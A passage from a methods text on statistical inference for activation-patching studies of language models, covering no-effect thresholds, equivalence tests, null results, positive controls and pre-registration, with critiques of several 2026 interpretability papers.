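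But the two sets of layers differ by construction in how much the patch changes. At the most similar layers, the activations are nearly the same with and without the system prompt, so replacing them does very little. At the least similar layers, the patch usually makes a much larger change. Usama and Chang show that similarity tends to fall as the change in activations grows. The test therefore mainly confirms that larger disturbances have larger effects on the output. A random change of equal length at the same five layers would be a fairer control.

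The layers may also differ in depth. In many of the models, similarity falls most steeply in the last 6% of the network, so the five least similar layers are probably close to the output, where a patch affects the answer more directly. In two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B, only one layer in each fell below the study's own cutoff for an affected layer, so four of the five "affected" layers didn't meet the definition. The Qwen model passed anyway, and SmolLM2 was the one that failed.

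#### A cutoff justified by its distance from the noise

Usama and Chang count a layer as changed if its similarity falls below 0.95. They justify this with a comparison of activations under identical prompts, where the similarity averaged 0.997 with a spread of 0.003, and state that the cutoff lies about 300 standard deviations below that average. Their figures give

$$\frac{0.997 - 0.95}{0.003} \approx 16$$

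For the distance to be 300 standard deviations, the spread would have to be about 0.00016.

A cutoff 16 standard deviations below the average is still far outside the noise, so layers below it have almost certainly changed. The error matters less than the study's decision to count layers above the cutoff as unchanged, which the noise does not justify. A layer with a similarity of 0.96 is about 12 standard deviations below the average for identical prompts, so its change is also real, and the noise level is no reason to treat it differently from a layer at 0.94.

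This affects one of the main findings, that safety instructions barely change the model's internal computation. On average, these instructions pushed 7.3% of layers below the cutoff, compared with 50.3% for instructions to adopt a persona. The comparison is informative, but the 7.3% depends on the cutoff. In OLMo-2-7B, the share of layers affected by the average system prompt rises from 54.5% with a cutoff of 0.90 to 81.8% with a cutoff of 0.99. The ranking of the models hardly changes over this range, so rankings are safer to report than shares.

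### Ways to justify a smallest effect of interest

The smallest effect of interest has to come from the claim. There are at least three reasonable ways to choose it.

The most common threshold is a share of the total effect. If the source and target runs differ by 7 logits, a threshold of 5% is 0.35 logits. The right share depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. An effect of 10% at another position is compatible with the claim that one token position carries most of the information, but not with the claim that no other position carries any. Researchers should calculate the share from the average total effect across pairs, not separately for each pair, because the ratio for a pair becomes unstable when its total effect is small.

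Twenty heads that each account for 4% of an effect would all fall below a 5% threshold, but together they might account for 80% of it. A researcher who wants to dismiss a group of components should therefore patch the whole group at once. Adding up their separate effects is only a rough substitute. In the second experiment by Yavuz, groups of neurons had about 80% of the effect predicted by summing their individual effects.

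Another option is to set the threshold at the effect needed to flip the answer. In the landmark example, the target run prefers "Rome" by 3 logits, so the patch has to move the output by more than 3 to change the answer. This threshold is easy to explain but differs from pair to pair. To get a single number, a researcher can decide how many changed answers would be negligible. Suppose the model prefers its original answer by 0.4 logits in one of 20 target runs and by at least 0.6 logits in the rest. A shift of 0.6 logits on every pair would flip only the answer with the 0.4-logit margin, so a researcher who regards one flip in 20 as negligible could use 0.6 as the threshold. A patch with the same mean effect could act more strongly on some pairs and flip more answers, so the study should also report the actual number of flips.

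A threshold that requires a patch to flip the model's preferred answer is usually too high for individual components. On the Lion King question, the smallest group of neurons that made the model prefer Simba contained four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. No single neuron was enough, so under this threshold, every neuron would have counted as having no effect.

The researcher can also base the threshold on the effect of a component already known to matter. For example, if a head in the accepted circuit moves the output by 1.2 logits, the study could treat a new head as relevant if its effect is at least half as large, or 0.6 logits. The researcher should measure the known head on the same prompts and with the same output measure, rather than rely on a published effect. The published effect may come from easier prompts, and it may be exaggerated if the head was chosen because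 it had the largest effect in a sweep.

For a mean effect in the landmark example, these methods give thresholds of 0.35 or 0.6 logits, and there is no formula for choosing between them. The researcher has to explain why an effect smaller than the chosen threshold would not change the conclusion. If the threshold is below the noise floor, the study needs higher precision, and if it is below the minimum detectable effect, the study needs more pairs. Neither problem is a reason to raise the threshold. Showing that an effect is smaller than the threshold also requires a test designed for that purpose.

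### Fixing the threshold before seeing the effects

A threshold can decide the result, so readers need to know whether the researcher chose it before or after seeing the data. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) are unusually open about this in *JudgeSense*. They tested whether 25 language models that grade other models' output change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded, using four grading tasks. For each judge, they measured how often its verdicts agreed across two wordings and subtracted how often they agreed when the same wording was repeated. Agreement under the same wording shows how noisy the verdicts are. The researchers also set a separate threshold of 0.02, or two verdicts in a hundred, for the smallest effect that matters in practice.

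Bellibatlu and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.02 after seeing the first judge's results. They disclose this, call the threshold "declared" rather than preregistered, and list which rules they had fixed before the main experiment. Rewording reduced agreement by 0.181 for rating coherence, 0.057 for checking facts, 0.045 for choosing the better response and 0.034 for judging relevance. Only the first two reductions are significantly larger than 0.02. We recalculated the tests for other thresholds, using the published standard errors and the same correction for four tests. All four reductions would be significantly larger than a threshold of 0.01, but only the one for coherence would be significantly larger than 0.03.

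Given the disclosure, readers know to check how much the results depend on the 0.02 threshold, though disclosing it does not make it the right one. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this check for another rule, which they adopted after a pilot, by reporting results with and without it. The rule excludes judges whose answers match on less than 90% of repeated questions. Including all judges reduces the coherence effect from 0.181 to 0.158 and leaves the conclusions unchanged.

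Yavuz also lists every rule that changed during the study. In the capital-city experiment, the original threshold for an effective group of neurons was half of the model's preference for the right answer. None of the 4,096 subsets reached it, so Yavuz switched to thresholds based on the effect of the full group. Half of that effect is only about 13% of the original preference, and at that threshold each question had between 15 and 306 minimal groups of neurons. Both results are correct, but a reader who saw only the second would not know that no subset had met the stricter original threshold.

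A small change to a rule can affect the results of a small study. Logits in bfloat16 move in steps, so exact ties between two answers are common. Yavuz at first counted a tie as a flip when testing subsets of neurons, but later stopped doing so. Partly because of this change, the number of Qwen questions on which two separate groups of neurons could each flip the answer fell from four to three out of ten.

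Researchers can usually set the threshold before seeing their main results, because they can measure the noise floor, the distance between the source and target runs, and the model's preference in each target run without applying the patch under test. They can then record the threshold and their reason for it in a dated file before running the first real patch. If they have to change the threshold later, they should report both thresholds, which results they already knew when the change was made, and how many conclusions change.

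## When does a null result show that a patch does nothing?

Reading a non-significant result as "no effect" is a mistake, as the earlier example of ten pairs with a mean effect of 0.3 logits showed. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of ten years of debate about statistical inference, count this as a mismatch between claim and method. An ordinary test can provide evidence against an effect of exactly zero, but not evidence that an effect is too small to matter. To support that claim, researchers need to fix a no-effect threshold in advance and use a test that can rule out larger effects.

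### The equivalence test, step by step

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the threshold, and the data have to rule this out. The standard version, which Patra and Jha trace to Schuirmann in 1987, consists of two one-sided tests. With a threshold of 0.6 logits for the landmark pairs, it works as follows:

1. Turn the threshold $\Delta$ into a band around zero, here from −0.6 to 0.6 logits.
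2. Compute the mean effect $\bar d$ and its standard error over the sampling units.
3. Test whether the mean lies above the lower edge, using $t_1 = (\bar d + \Delta)/SE$.
4. Test whether it lies below the upper edge, using $t_2 = (\Delta - \bar d)/SE$.
5. Compare both values with the one-sided 5% limit, which is 1.83 for ten pairs and about 1.65 for large samples. If both exceed it, the mean effect is negligible by the chosen threshold.

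For the ten pairs with a mean of 0.3 logits and a standard error of 0.52, $t_1$ is 1.73 and $t_2$ is 0.58. Both are too small for us to conclude that the effect is negligible. If 100 pairs with the same spread had a mean of 0.1, the two values would be 4.3 and 3.0, and we could conclude that the effect is negligible.

Running two tests at 5% keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%. The true mean cannot lie beyond both edges of the band, so at most one of the two tests can produce a false rejection.

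Equivalently, the patch passes if the 90% confidence interval for the mean lies entirely inside the band. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side. It runs from −0.65 to 1.25 logits for the ten pairs and from −0.17 to 0.37 for the 100 pairs. Even the 100 pairs would narrowly fail with the stricter threshold of 0.35 logits, which is 5% of the distance between source and target runs.

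### Four possible results

Combining the equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives four possible results. The examples below are calculated from the threshold of 0.6 logits and a standard deviation of 1.64.

| Conclusion | Pairs | Mean effect | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 100 | 2.0 | 1.67 to 2.33 | 1.73 to 2.27 |
| Negligible effect | 100 | 0.1 | −0.23 to 0.43 | −0.17 to 0.37 |
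| Real but negligible effect | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| Undecided | 10 | 0.3 | −0.87 to 1.47 | −0.65 to 1.25 |

The patch in the third row almost certainly has an effect, but one too small to matter for the claim. Researchers who look only at the p-value would report this patch as a finding and the one in the last row as a null, although the last row is compatible with a much larger effect.

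An interval can also exclude zero and still contain the threshold. Patra and Jha use the example of a school district testing a reading app. The district decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost, and the trial gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.58. The app probably helps, but the gain may be too small to justify the cost. Similarly, a patch with a mean effect of 0.5 logits and an interval of 0.2 to 0.8 probably has an effect, but that effect may be below the threshold.

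### How many pairs an equivalence test needs

Suppose the patch truly has a mean effect of zero. To pass, the sample mean must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside both edges of the band. The middle 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its center, so 80% power requires the threshold to be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors from zero. Solving for the number of pairs gives

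$$n = 8.6\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

A threshold of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 214 pairs. The landmark pairs have a standard deviation of 1.63 logits, so a threshold of 0.6 logits requires about 63 pairs and a threshold of 0.35 logits requires about 186.

Detecting an effect as large as the threshold takes almost as many pairs as showing that any effect is smaller than the threshold, since the factors are 7.85 and 8.6. Showing absence seems to need more pairs mainly because the threshold is usually much smaller than the effect a researcher hopes to find. The calculation for showing absence assumes the most favorable case, a true effect of exactly zero. If the true mean is half the threshold, the factor rises from 8.6 to about 25, and a threshold of 0.2 standard deviations takes roughly 620 pairs (arithmetic).

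Small studies can't meet a strict no-effect threshold even when the sample mean is exactly zero. The next table gives the largest effect that remains plausible in that case, calculated as the one-sided 5% limit divided by the square root of the number of pairs.

| Pairs | Mean effects still open, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5 | up to 0.95 |
| 10 | up to 0.58 |
| 20 | up to 0.39 |
| 50 | up to 0.24 |
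| 100 | up to 0.17 |

A mean effect of exactly zero across ten landmark pairs would still be compatible with a true effect of up to 0.95 logits. Similarly, zero flips in ten pairs is compatible with a true flip rate of up to 31%.

### Reporting the tightest band

Many studies reach a null result without having fixed a threshold. They can still report the narrowest band that would pass the equivalence test:

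$$\text{bound} = |\bar d| + t^{*} \times SE$$

where $t^{*}$ is the one-sided 5% limit. For the ten pairs with a mean of 0.3, the bound is 1.25 logits. The data exclude larger mean effects in either direction at the 5% level, but 1.25 logits is 18% of the distance between Paris and Rome in the original example.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used this approach to test whether language models can tell when someone has altered their activations. The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that an altered run gets a higher "something changed" score than an unaltered one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5, and the result over 11,216 pairs of runs on two models was 0.5007. The narrowest band that passes at the 5% level is about 0.11 percentage points on either side of chance. Ferrara argues that reporting the band removes the need to choose a threshold, though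 a paper must still justify calling the band small enough. Ferrara's justification is that no monitoring scheme could use a signal that orders one extra case correctly in a thousand.

A related measure of discrimination had an interval that excluded zero, so by the table above, the effect would be real but negligible. Ferrara rejects that reading because the estimate depends on how to treat answers that the software could not parse. Dropping them gives 0.0039, while counting them as "no change detected" gives −0.1217. If this measure and AUROC keep roughly the same ratio, the second value corresponds to an AUROC about 2 percentage points below chance, far outside the reported band, which covers only sampling uncertainty under one scoring rule. It is still reasonable to conclude that the models cannot usefully report the change, but the results don't justify a precision of a tenth of a percentage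 point.

Zhang and Yang (2026) report the same kind of band in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which studies how scores for research proposals change when a newer version of a model replaces the old one as judge. In one test, giving both versions the same facts changed the gap between their scores by 0.060 standard deviations, and the data exclude changes of 0.143 or more. Zhang and Yang call such figures *exclusion bounds* and do not claim equivalence, because they derived the bands from the data instead of fixing them beforehand. Where a bound is larger than a defensible smallest effect of interest, they call the result inconclusive rather than null.

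An exploratory comparison suggested that descriptions of a proposal's defects narrow the gap by 0.214 standard deviations. A planned replication with 33 proposals on another model family gave −0.082, and Zhang and Yang describe it as a null that "killed" the first result. But the replication's 95% interval, from −0.493 to 0.329, includes 0.214, and its calculated chance of detecting an effect of that size was only about 27%. Their appendix lists the replication result as inconclusive, which is the better reading.

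The two papers calculate the band in the same way, and its error rate is valid in both. Setting a threshold in advance matters little when the band is far below any threshold a critic might propose. But if the band is close to a plausible threshold, a researcher who sets the threshold afterwards can choose the conclusion, so "exclusion bound" is the safer term, and it also suits most small patching studies.

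#### The minimum detectable effect of a null result

A study can also report the smallest effect it could have detected. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested warnings that tell an AI agent when one of its tools has probably returned bad data. Several comparisons found no difference, including one between a specific diagnosis and a generic caution. For these nulls, they used simulation to estimate a minimum detectable effect of 17 to 19 percentage points with 114 pairs (57 tasks on each of two models). They conclude that the nulls do not establish equivalence.

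That conclusion is right for a study that fixed no threshold in advance, but the minimum detectable effect makes some of the null results look weaker than they are. When no tool had failed, agents completed the same number of tasks with and without the monitor, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −5.3 to 5.3 points. That interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 8 points, not 17. The simulation may have assumed that the two conditions would disagree on more tasks than they did. The interval is a better guide than the minimum detectable effect to which differences this null result rules out.

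A patch can have a mean effect of zero and still change individual outputs. In the same comparison, the monitor rescued five runs and spoiled five others. Similarly, a patch that raises the logit difference by 2 on half the pairs and lowers it by 2 on the other half has a mean effect of zero. With about 95 pairs, it would usually pass an equivalence test with a threshold of 0.6 logits, although it changes every output. Showing that a patch does nothing therefore requires checking the individual effects as well as the mean.

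### Bayesian versions

Bayesian methods combine the data with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which effects are plausible before the study. Patra and Jha list two Bayesian methods that researchers use to support claims that an effect is absent.

A Bayesian analysis can use the same kind of band as the equivalence test, called a *region of practical equivalence*, and give the probability that the true mean lies inside it. For the ten pairs with a mean of 0.3 logits, a flat prior gives a probability of about 65% for a band of ±0.6 (arithmetic). Many readers find this probability easier to interpret than a p-value, but 65% is clearly too low to dismiss the patch.

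A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, here an effect of exactly zero and an effect drawn from the prior. The result depends heavily on the prior. If effects follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the same ten pairs favor zero by 1.9 to 1. With a standard deviation of 5 logits, they favor zero by about 8 to 1 (both calculated with the standard error treated as known). The ratio rises because the wider prior spreads its predictions over effects as large as 10 logits, so it predicts a small effect poorly. A Bayes factor that favors zero supports an effect of exactly zero over that one alternative, which is different from showing that the effect is negligible. For most patching studies, the band is closer to what the researcher wants to know.

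### Moving activations between two Pythia models

A negative result from 2026 contains several kinds of null. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to pass an intermediate step of reasoning from one language model to another without using text. Both models read the same passage and a question that requires combining several facts. A linear map then translated the activations at layer 8 of the smaller model, Pythia-160M, into the format of layer 16 of the larger one, Pythia-410M. The map worked well by the usual measure, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between translated and real activations. The researchers injected the translated activations into the larger model and counted how often its output contained the right answer, using 396 questions. (One control used 383.)

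| What they put into the larger model | Right answers | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | baseline |
| The model's own activations | 8.8% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| Translated activations, added at a scale of 0.01 | 9.3% | +0.4 (−0.4 to 1.3) |
| A blend, at a strength of 0.30 | 4.9% | −4.0 (−5.5 to −2.4) |
| Translated activations, replacing the originals | 0.3% | −8.6 (−10.2 to −7.0) |
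| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% | −8.1 (−9.7 to −6.6) |
| Translated activations from another question | 0.5% | −8.6 (−10.4 to −7.0) |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.0% | −8.8 (−10.5 to −7.2) |

Injecting the model's own activations produced no detectable change in accuracy. If the injection code had damaged the computation, accuracy would probably have changed, so the code is unlikely to explain the damage in the other conditions.

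The null result for added activations supports a narrow practical claim, that this method at this strength does not produce a gain of more than 2 points. The interval pools 1,188 comparisons from three runs, but the runs share the same 396 questions. If the three results for each question always agreed, the interval would widen to about −1.0 to 1.9 points (arithmetic), which still excludes a gain of that size.

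This null result is weak evidence about whether the translated activations carry usable information. The translated vectors had an average length of 0.85 before rescaling, compared with 69 for the model's own activations. At a scale of 0.01, the added vector was therefore about 0.01% or 1% of the normal length, depending on whether the researchers rescaled it first. Perhaps no vector that small would have improved the answers, even one that contained the correct answer. The experiment included no condition that should have succeeded, so readers cannot tell whether the signal was useless or too weak.

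The replacements are not null results, since they eliminated nearly every right answer. But accuracy was close to zero in every replacement condition, which makes the conditions hard to compare. Zhang and Xin take the failure of activations from another question as a sign that the match between activation and question matters. However, the matched and rescaled activations gave about three right answers in 396, and the mismatched ones gave about two in 383. With accuracy this close to zero, the experiment cannot show whether matched activations work better than mismatched ones.

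Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this pair of models, this task and this kind of map, and they acknowledge that the baseline was low. Within those limits, the result is solid evidence that activations can match closely in cosine similarity without being interchangeable. A better test of transfer would use questions that the larger model usually answers correctly when it has the missing fact.

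### Nulls that more pairs cannot cure

A narrow interval around zero is strong evidence that the patch the researcher ran had little effect, but it can still be misleading about the component, for reasons unrelated to the number of pairs.

#### Backup components

When a patch removes a component's contribution, later components may compensate. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien, Conmy and colleagues, 2022), which identified the circuit for the John and Mary task, found this in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads normally copy the right name to the output, but disabling all three at once reduced the model's preference for that name by only about 5%, because other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that disabling one attention layer caused a later layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout,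 a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have trained it to compensate. Ferrara notes that because of such self-repair, a strong intervention on an active component can have only a weak effect on the output.

Suppose a head contributes 2 logits and its backups restore 1.9 of them when it is removed, so the measured effect is 0.1 logits. If the standard deviation across pairs is 0.3, ten pairs give an upper bound of 0.27 logits, which is below a threshold of 0.6. The study could correctly conclude that the model can do without this head, but not that the head does nothing.

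To check for compensation, the researcher can patch the head while holding all later components at their values from the unpatched run. This isolates the head's direct contribution to the output. If the effect is large when the later components are held fixed but small when they can change, this suggests that they compensate for the patch.

#### Redundant routes

Two components may also always carry the same information, so either is enough. The result then depends on the direction of the patch. For example, the target prompt may contain a random word instead of a landmark, so the target run has no information about Paris.

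| How the model uses the two components | Copying one of them from source to target | Copying one of them from target to source |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Restores the answer | No effect |
| It needs both | No effect | Removes the answer |

Patching in both directions is a quick first check for redundancy. A more general check is a joint patch, which replaces two components at once. If each has an effect of 0.1 logits alone and the two together have an effect of 3 logits, the separate nulls were due to redundancy. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 joint patches, so it is more practical to patch a whole group of suspected heads in both directions and split the group only if patching it has an effect.

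#### The wrong position

Information moves through the network, so a patch can come too late or at the wrong token. By a late layer, the model may already have copied the landmark's name from the earlier position to the last token, so overwriting the earlier position would change nothing. In the rhyming experiment by Ma and Rui, Gemma-3-27B stopped depending on the last word of the line around layer 30. A researcher who patched only that word at layer 35 would have found a null result, however many couplets they tested. A null result therefore supports a claim only about the position and layer that were patched.

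#### A saturated output measure

If the outcome measure cannot change, a patching experiment will find no effect even when the patch has one. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Ferrara tested, gave the same answer on every scorable trial when asked whether its computation had changed, so the AUROC was exactly 0.500. But its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. More trials would have made the null result for the yes-or-no answer look more precise. Before running a patching study, researchers can check that the unpatched outputs are not already at the measure's floor or ceiling.

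#### An undertrained probe or map

Some patches rely on a fitted component, such as a probe or a linear map, and a poor fit can look like a precise null result. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to find signs of error in a model's activations that its output confidence doesn't already show. For one small Qwen model, probes trained on fewer than 450 examples per dimension found almost nothing, and repeated training runs agreed closely because they all had too little data. The signal appeared with more than 600 examples per dimension.

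### Positive controls

A positive control is a patch that should have an effect. If it shows none, a null result for the patch under test is weak evidence that the patch does nothing. Ferrara ran two such checks. The first used a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to report altered activations. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the alterations were not in its training data, so the scoring can register a correct report. The second was a linear probe on the activations, which recognized altered runs with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, so the activations contained information that the models did not report. These checks make the null much more convincing than the narrow interval alone does. They do not show that the scoring would detect a weak ability, because the trained model made no errors.

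A patching study can build similar controls from the prompts it already has:

1. Replace the residual stream at every token position of one layer. If the source and target prompts have the same number of tokens, the output should match the source run apart from rounding. A mismatch points to a bug.
2. Patch a site that is already known to matter, with the same prompts and output measure. If this has no effect, the prompts or the measure are probably unsuitable.
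3. Weaken that patch until its effect is about as large as the no-effect threshold, by mixing the source activation with the target's own. Then run the planned analysis on new pairs. If it usually misses the weakened effect, it cannot support a claim that smaller effects are absent.

The third control is the most demanding and the most useful for a null result, because it tests whether the study can detect an effect of the size that the claim depends on. For the landmark pairs, this would mean weakening a patch with an effect of 3.5 logits until its effect is only 0.6 logits.

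## When should a patching study be called illustrative rather than evidential?

A patching study is illustrative if it shows what happened on the prompt pairs that the researcher ran, and evidential if it supports a claim about a stated population of prompts, with a stated uncertainty. The same data can be evidential for one claim and illustrative for another, so the number of pairs does not determine which label fits. One flipped answer shows that a patch can change an answer, but a thousand pairs from one template provide little evidence about other templates. Patra and Jha give the general rule that a result supports a claim only if the claim, the way the researcher collected and analyzed the data, and the guarantee of the statistical method fit together.

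### Five claims and the least design for each

Most claims in patching papers fall into five kinds. The table gives invented examples based on the landmark sentences.

| Claim | A sentence that suitable data support | A sentence that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| An effect can occur | "Copying the layer-20 state over 'Tower' changed the answer from Rome to Paris, and a state from an unrelated prompt did not." | "The model stores locations at layer 20." |
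| It is typical of a kind of prompt | "The patch flipped 36 of 40 landmark sentences drawn at random from our list, so the rate for the list is probably between 76% and 97%." | "The patch transfers facts from one prompt to another." |
| One site matters more than another | "On 40 new pairs, patching layer 20 moved the output 1.2 logits further than patching layer 10 (95% interval 0.7 to 1.7)." | "Layer 20 matters and layer 10 does not, because only layer 20 was significant." |
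| A site does not matter | "Patching this head alone changes the mean output by less than 0.35 logits on such sentences." | "The model does not use this head." |
| The finding holds across models | "The effect was positive in all six models, which come from six developers." | "Language models look up landmarks in their middle layers." |

To show that an effect can occur, a researcher needs one prompt pair, a patch that could have failed, and a control patch of similar size that does fail. The output measure must also match the claim. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* patches attention heads between prompts that share a template and answer format but ask for different computations. It records the change in both answers' log-probabilities and how often the top answer changes. A shift in log-probability alone shows only that the patch affects the model. To claim that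 the patch transfers a computation, a researcher needs at least a change in the top answer.

To support a claim about what is typical, a study needs a written rule for which prompts count, a random sample of those prompts, and enough independent units. If every unit flips, the exact 95% confidence interval supports "more than half" with six units and "more than 80%" with 17. Both numbers are higher if even one unit doesn't flip. For effects measured in logits, the required number depends on the smallest effect of interest. The study should also list the effect on each pair, since the mean doesn't show how much the pairs differ.

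A researcher comparing two sites has to patch both on the same pairs and test the difference directly. The researcher also has to choose the sites beforehand or on other pairs, and the two patches should change the activations by similar amounts. Even a sound comparison shows only where the model depends on something. In another test, *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* sets a group of heads to zero at every token, then restores their normal values over either the prompt or the answer. If restoring them over the prompt repairs the damage, the model needs these heads before it starts writing, but the information they carry remains unknown.

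To claim that a site does not matter, a study needs a threshold fixed in advance, an equivalence test and a positive control. Nadaf met the first two requirements in one test, with a band of 0.4 standard deviations on either side of zero. The effect passed because its 95% interval, −0.334 to 0.139, lay inside the band. But the 195 test items came from only 75 prompts, and Nadaf acknowledges that the result is no longer comfortably inside the band when prompts are the unit of analysis. In the worst case, where all items from the same prompt always agree, the interval would widen to about −0.48 to 0.28 (calculated here) and extend outside the band, so the test would be inconclusive.

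A bound on an effect also applies only to the setting in which it was measured. Zhang and Yang point out that their bounds do not rule out small effects that build up when a model repeatedly revises the same text. Similarly, a head with a negligible effect on the next token could still matter over a long answer.

For a claim across models, each model is one unit, and models from the same family are not independent. A sign test needs at least six independent models, all with an effect in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. A result from fewer models can still be evidential for the models tested.

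*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows that a pattern across a few models may not hold for a new one. The study concerns *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. Pinto compared the vector strength needed in ordinary chat with the strength needed when the same model works as an agent that calls tools. A measurement taken before the models wrote any text ranked this difference perfectly across four model families, and again across five. Pinto then registered a prediction that a new model, Gemma 3 12B, would need a stronger vector in the agent setting. It needed only 62% of the strength it needed in chat.

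### A decision procedure

These requirements can be turned into seven checks, which a researcher or reader applies to one claim at a time:

1. Write the claim as a single sentence. If it says only that an effect can occur, check the controls and skip the rest.
2. State the population, including the rule for choosing prompts and any filter.
3. Count the independent units, which may be templates, questions or models rather than rows of data.
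4. Calculate the minimum detectable effect for that number of units. It should be below the smallest effect of interest.
5. Check that the researcher fixed the threshold, the output measure and the number of pairs before running the first real patch.
6. Check that a control patch rules out mere disturbance. For a claim of no effect, check that a positive control succeeds.
7. Check that the pairs used to choose the site are different from the pairs used to test it.

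Some failures make a study illustrative, while others only narrow its claim. Patra and Jha make a similar distinction. They say the choice of what to sample limits how far a result applies and how precise it is, but rarely makes it invalid, whereas repeated checking, selective reporting and undisclosed analysis choices can all invalidate an error rate. In their simulation of studies with no true effect, testing 100 times as the data came in and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false positive in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for a method designed for repeated checking.

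| Problem | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| The pairs come from a few templates | It narrows to those templates |
| A filter keeps only correct answers | It narrows to prompts that the model answers correctly |
| The study uses one model | It narrows to that model |
| The minimum detectable effect is too large | A null result is undecided, and a significant effect is probably exaggerated |
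| No rule defines the population | The study is illustrative beyond the listed pairs |
| There are too few independent units for any result to settle the claim | The study is illustrative for that claim |
| The researcher chose the threshold after seeing the effects | The study is illustrative, unless every defensible threshold gives the same conclusion |
| The same pairs served to choose and test the site, without correction | The site is only a candidate |
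| No control matches the size of the disturbance | The study shows a change in output, but not what caused it |

Four published studies show how the labels work in practice:

- The JSON transplant by Galeone and colleagues is illustrative, because it had no control transplant and the location of the patch may have guaranteed its success.
- Ma and Rui provide evidence that patching the line break can redirect the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but their rates are illustrative for couplets in general, since five similar word pairs are not a random draw from a stated population.
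- The system-prompt study by Usama and Chang is illustrative, because its patch changed the "affected" layers far more than the control layers, and more than ten requests would not fix that.
- Zhang and Xin provide evidence that their method, at the strength they tested, gains less than 2 percentage points on such questions, but their study is illustrative on whether translated activations carry usable information. (Even passing the message as text left accuracy at 8.3%, compared with 8.8% for no message, so no condition showed that a gain was possible.)

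### Planning a study before the first run

Pre-registration means publishing the hypothesis, the measure and the analysis before collecting the data. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of ordinary psychology articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the plan, before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, which would explain part of the gap, but the full gap is hard to explain without some selective reporting in the ordinary articles.

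#### A registered experiment that never ran

Pinto planned to edit the format of an agent's prompt while keeping the task the same, to test whether the format causes the change in steering strength. The experiment would have cost about $205. Pinto first ran a free check of whether the planned measure could rank the edits. The measure could not rank them in any of the six combinations of model family and readout, so Pinto did not run the experiment.

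According to the paper's more detailed account, the experiment had enough budget and statistical power but lacked a usable measure, so more runs would not have helped. A summary table in the paper describes the registered verdict as "unreachable at the affordable design", which suggests instead that the sample was too small. Using only the earliest readout would have allowed part of the experiment to go ahead on two model families, but Pinto rejected this because it meant choosing the readout after seeing which one worked.

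Another of Pinto's registered tests, which has not yet been run, is limited mainly by sample size. It would correlate two published predictors of steering with the measured differences across four models. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation gives a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. A fifth model would lower the minimum to 2/120, or 0.017.

Pinto also checked whether the analysis code could produce the registered outcomes. For two of the 299 registered decision rules, both from the same finished study, the code could not output either possible result. Pinto wrote the missing code after seeing the data. Running the analysis on invented data for each possible outcome would catch this problem before the study starts.

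#### A pilot kept apart from the test

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) ran a technical pilot before the registered test in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. A trained network translated one model's activation for a question into a second model's format. The patch placed the translated activation at the end of the prompt "Answer:", and the second model continued from there. A trial succeeded if the generated text was closer to the source question than to any of 19 others. The registered criterion required more successes than in a control that patched in the activation for a wrong question.

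The pilot revealed two technical faults. Without a penalty for repetition, the second model wrote strings of repeated symbols, and replacing the activation at the first token ruined its output. Cárdenas Piepereit fixed both before the main test and used the same settings for the real patch and the control. It is unclear from the description whether the pilot used the same questions as the test. Using different ones would have been safer.

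One of three model pairs met the criterion, with 7 successes in 30 trials against none for the control and a corrected p-value of 0.047. But the 30 trials came from 10 questions with three seeds each. With the question as the sampling unit, the result passes only if the seven successes came from seven different questions. If they came from six, the corrected p-value would be 0.09. If they came from three, the fewest possible, it would be 0.25 even before correction (all calculated from these counts). Registration kept the criterion from changing after the results, but the registered analysis still counted repeated trials on the same question as independent.

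Cárdenas Piepereit concludes only that an activation pattern had a causal effect in another model, not that its meaning transferred, because even in the trials counted as successful, the second model usually did not answer the source question. For example, the activation for "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle.

### False positives that more prompts do not remove

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis, standard at the time, did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar artifacts, because many of them also "explain" networks with random weights.

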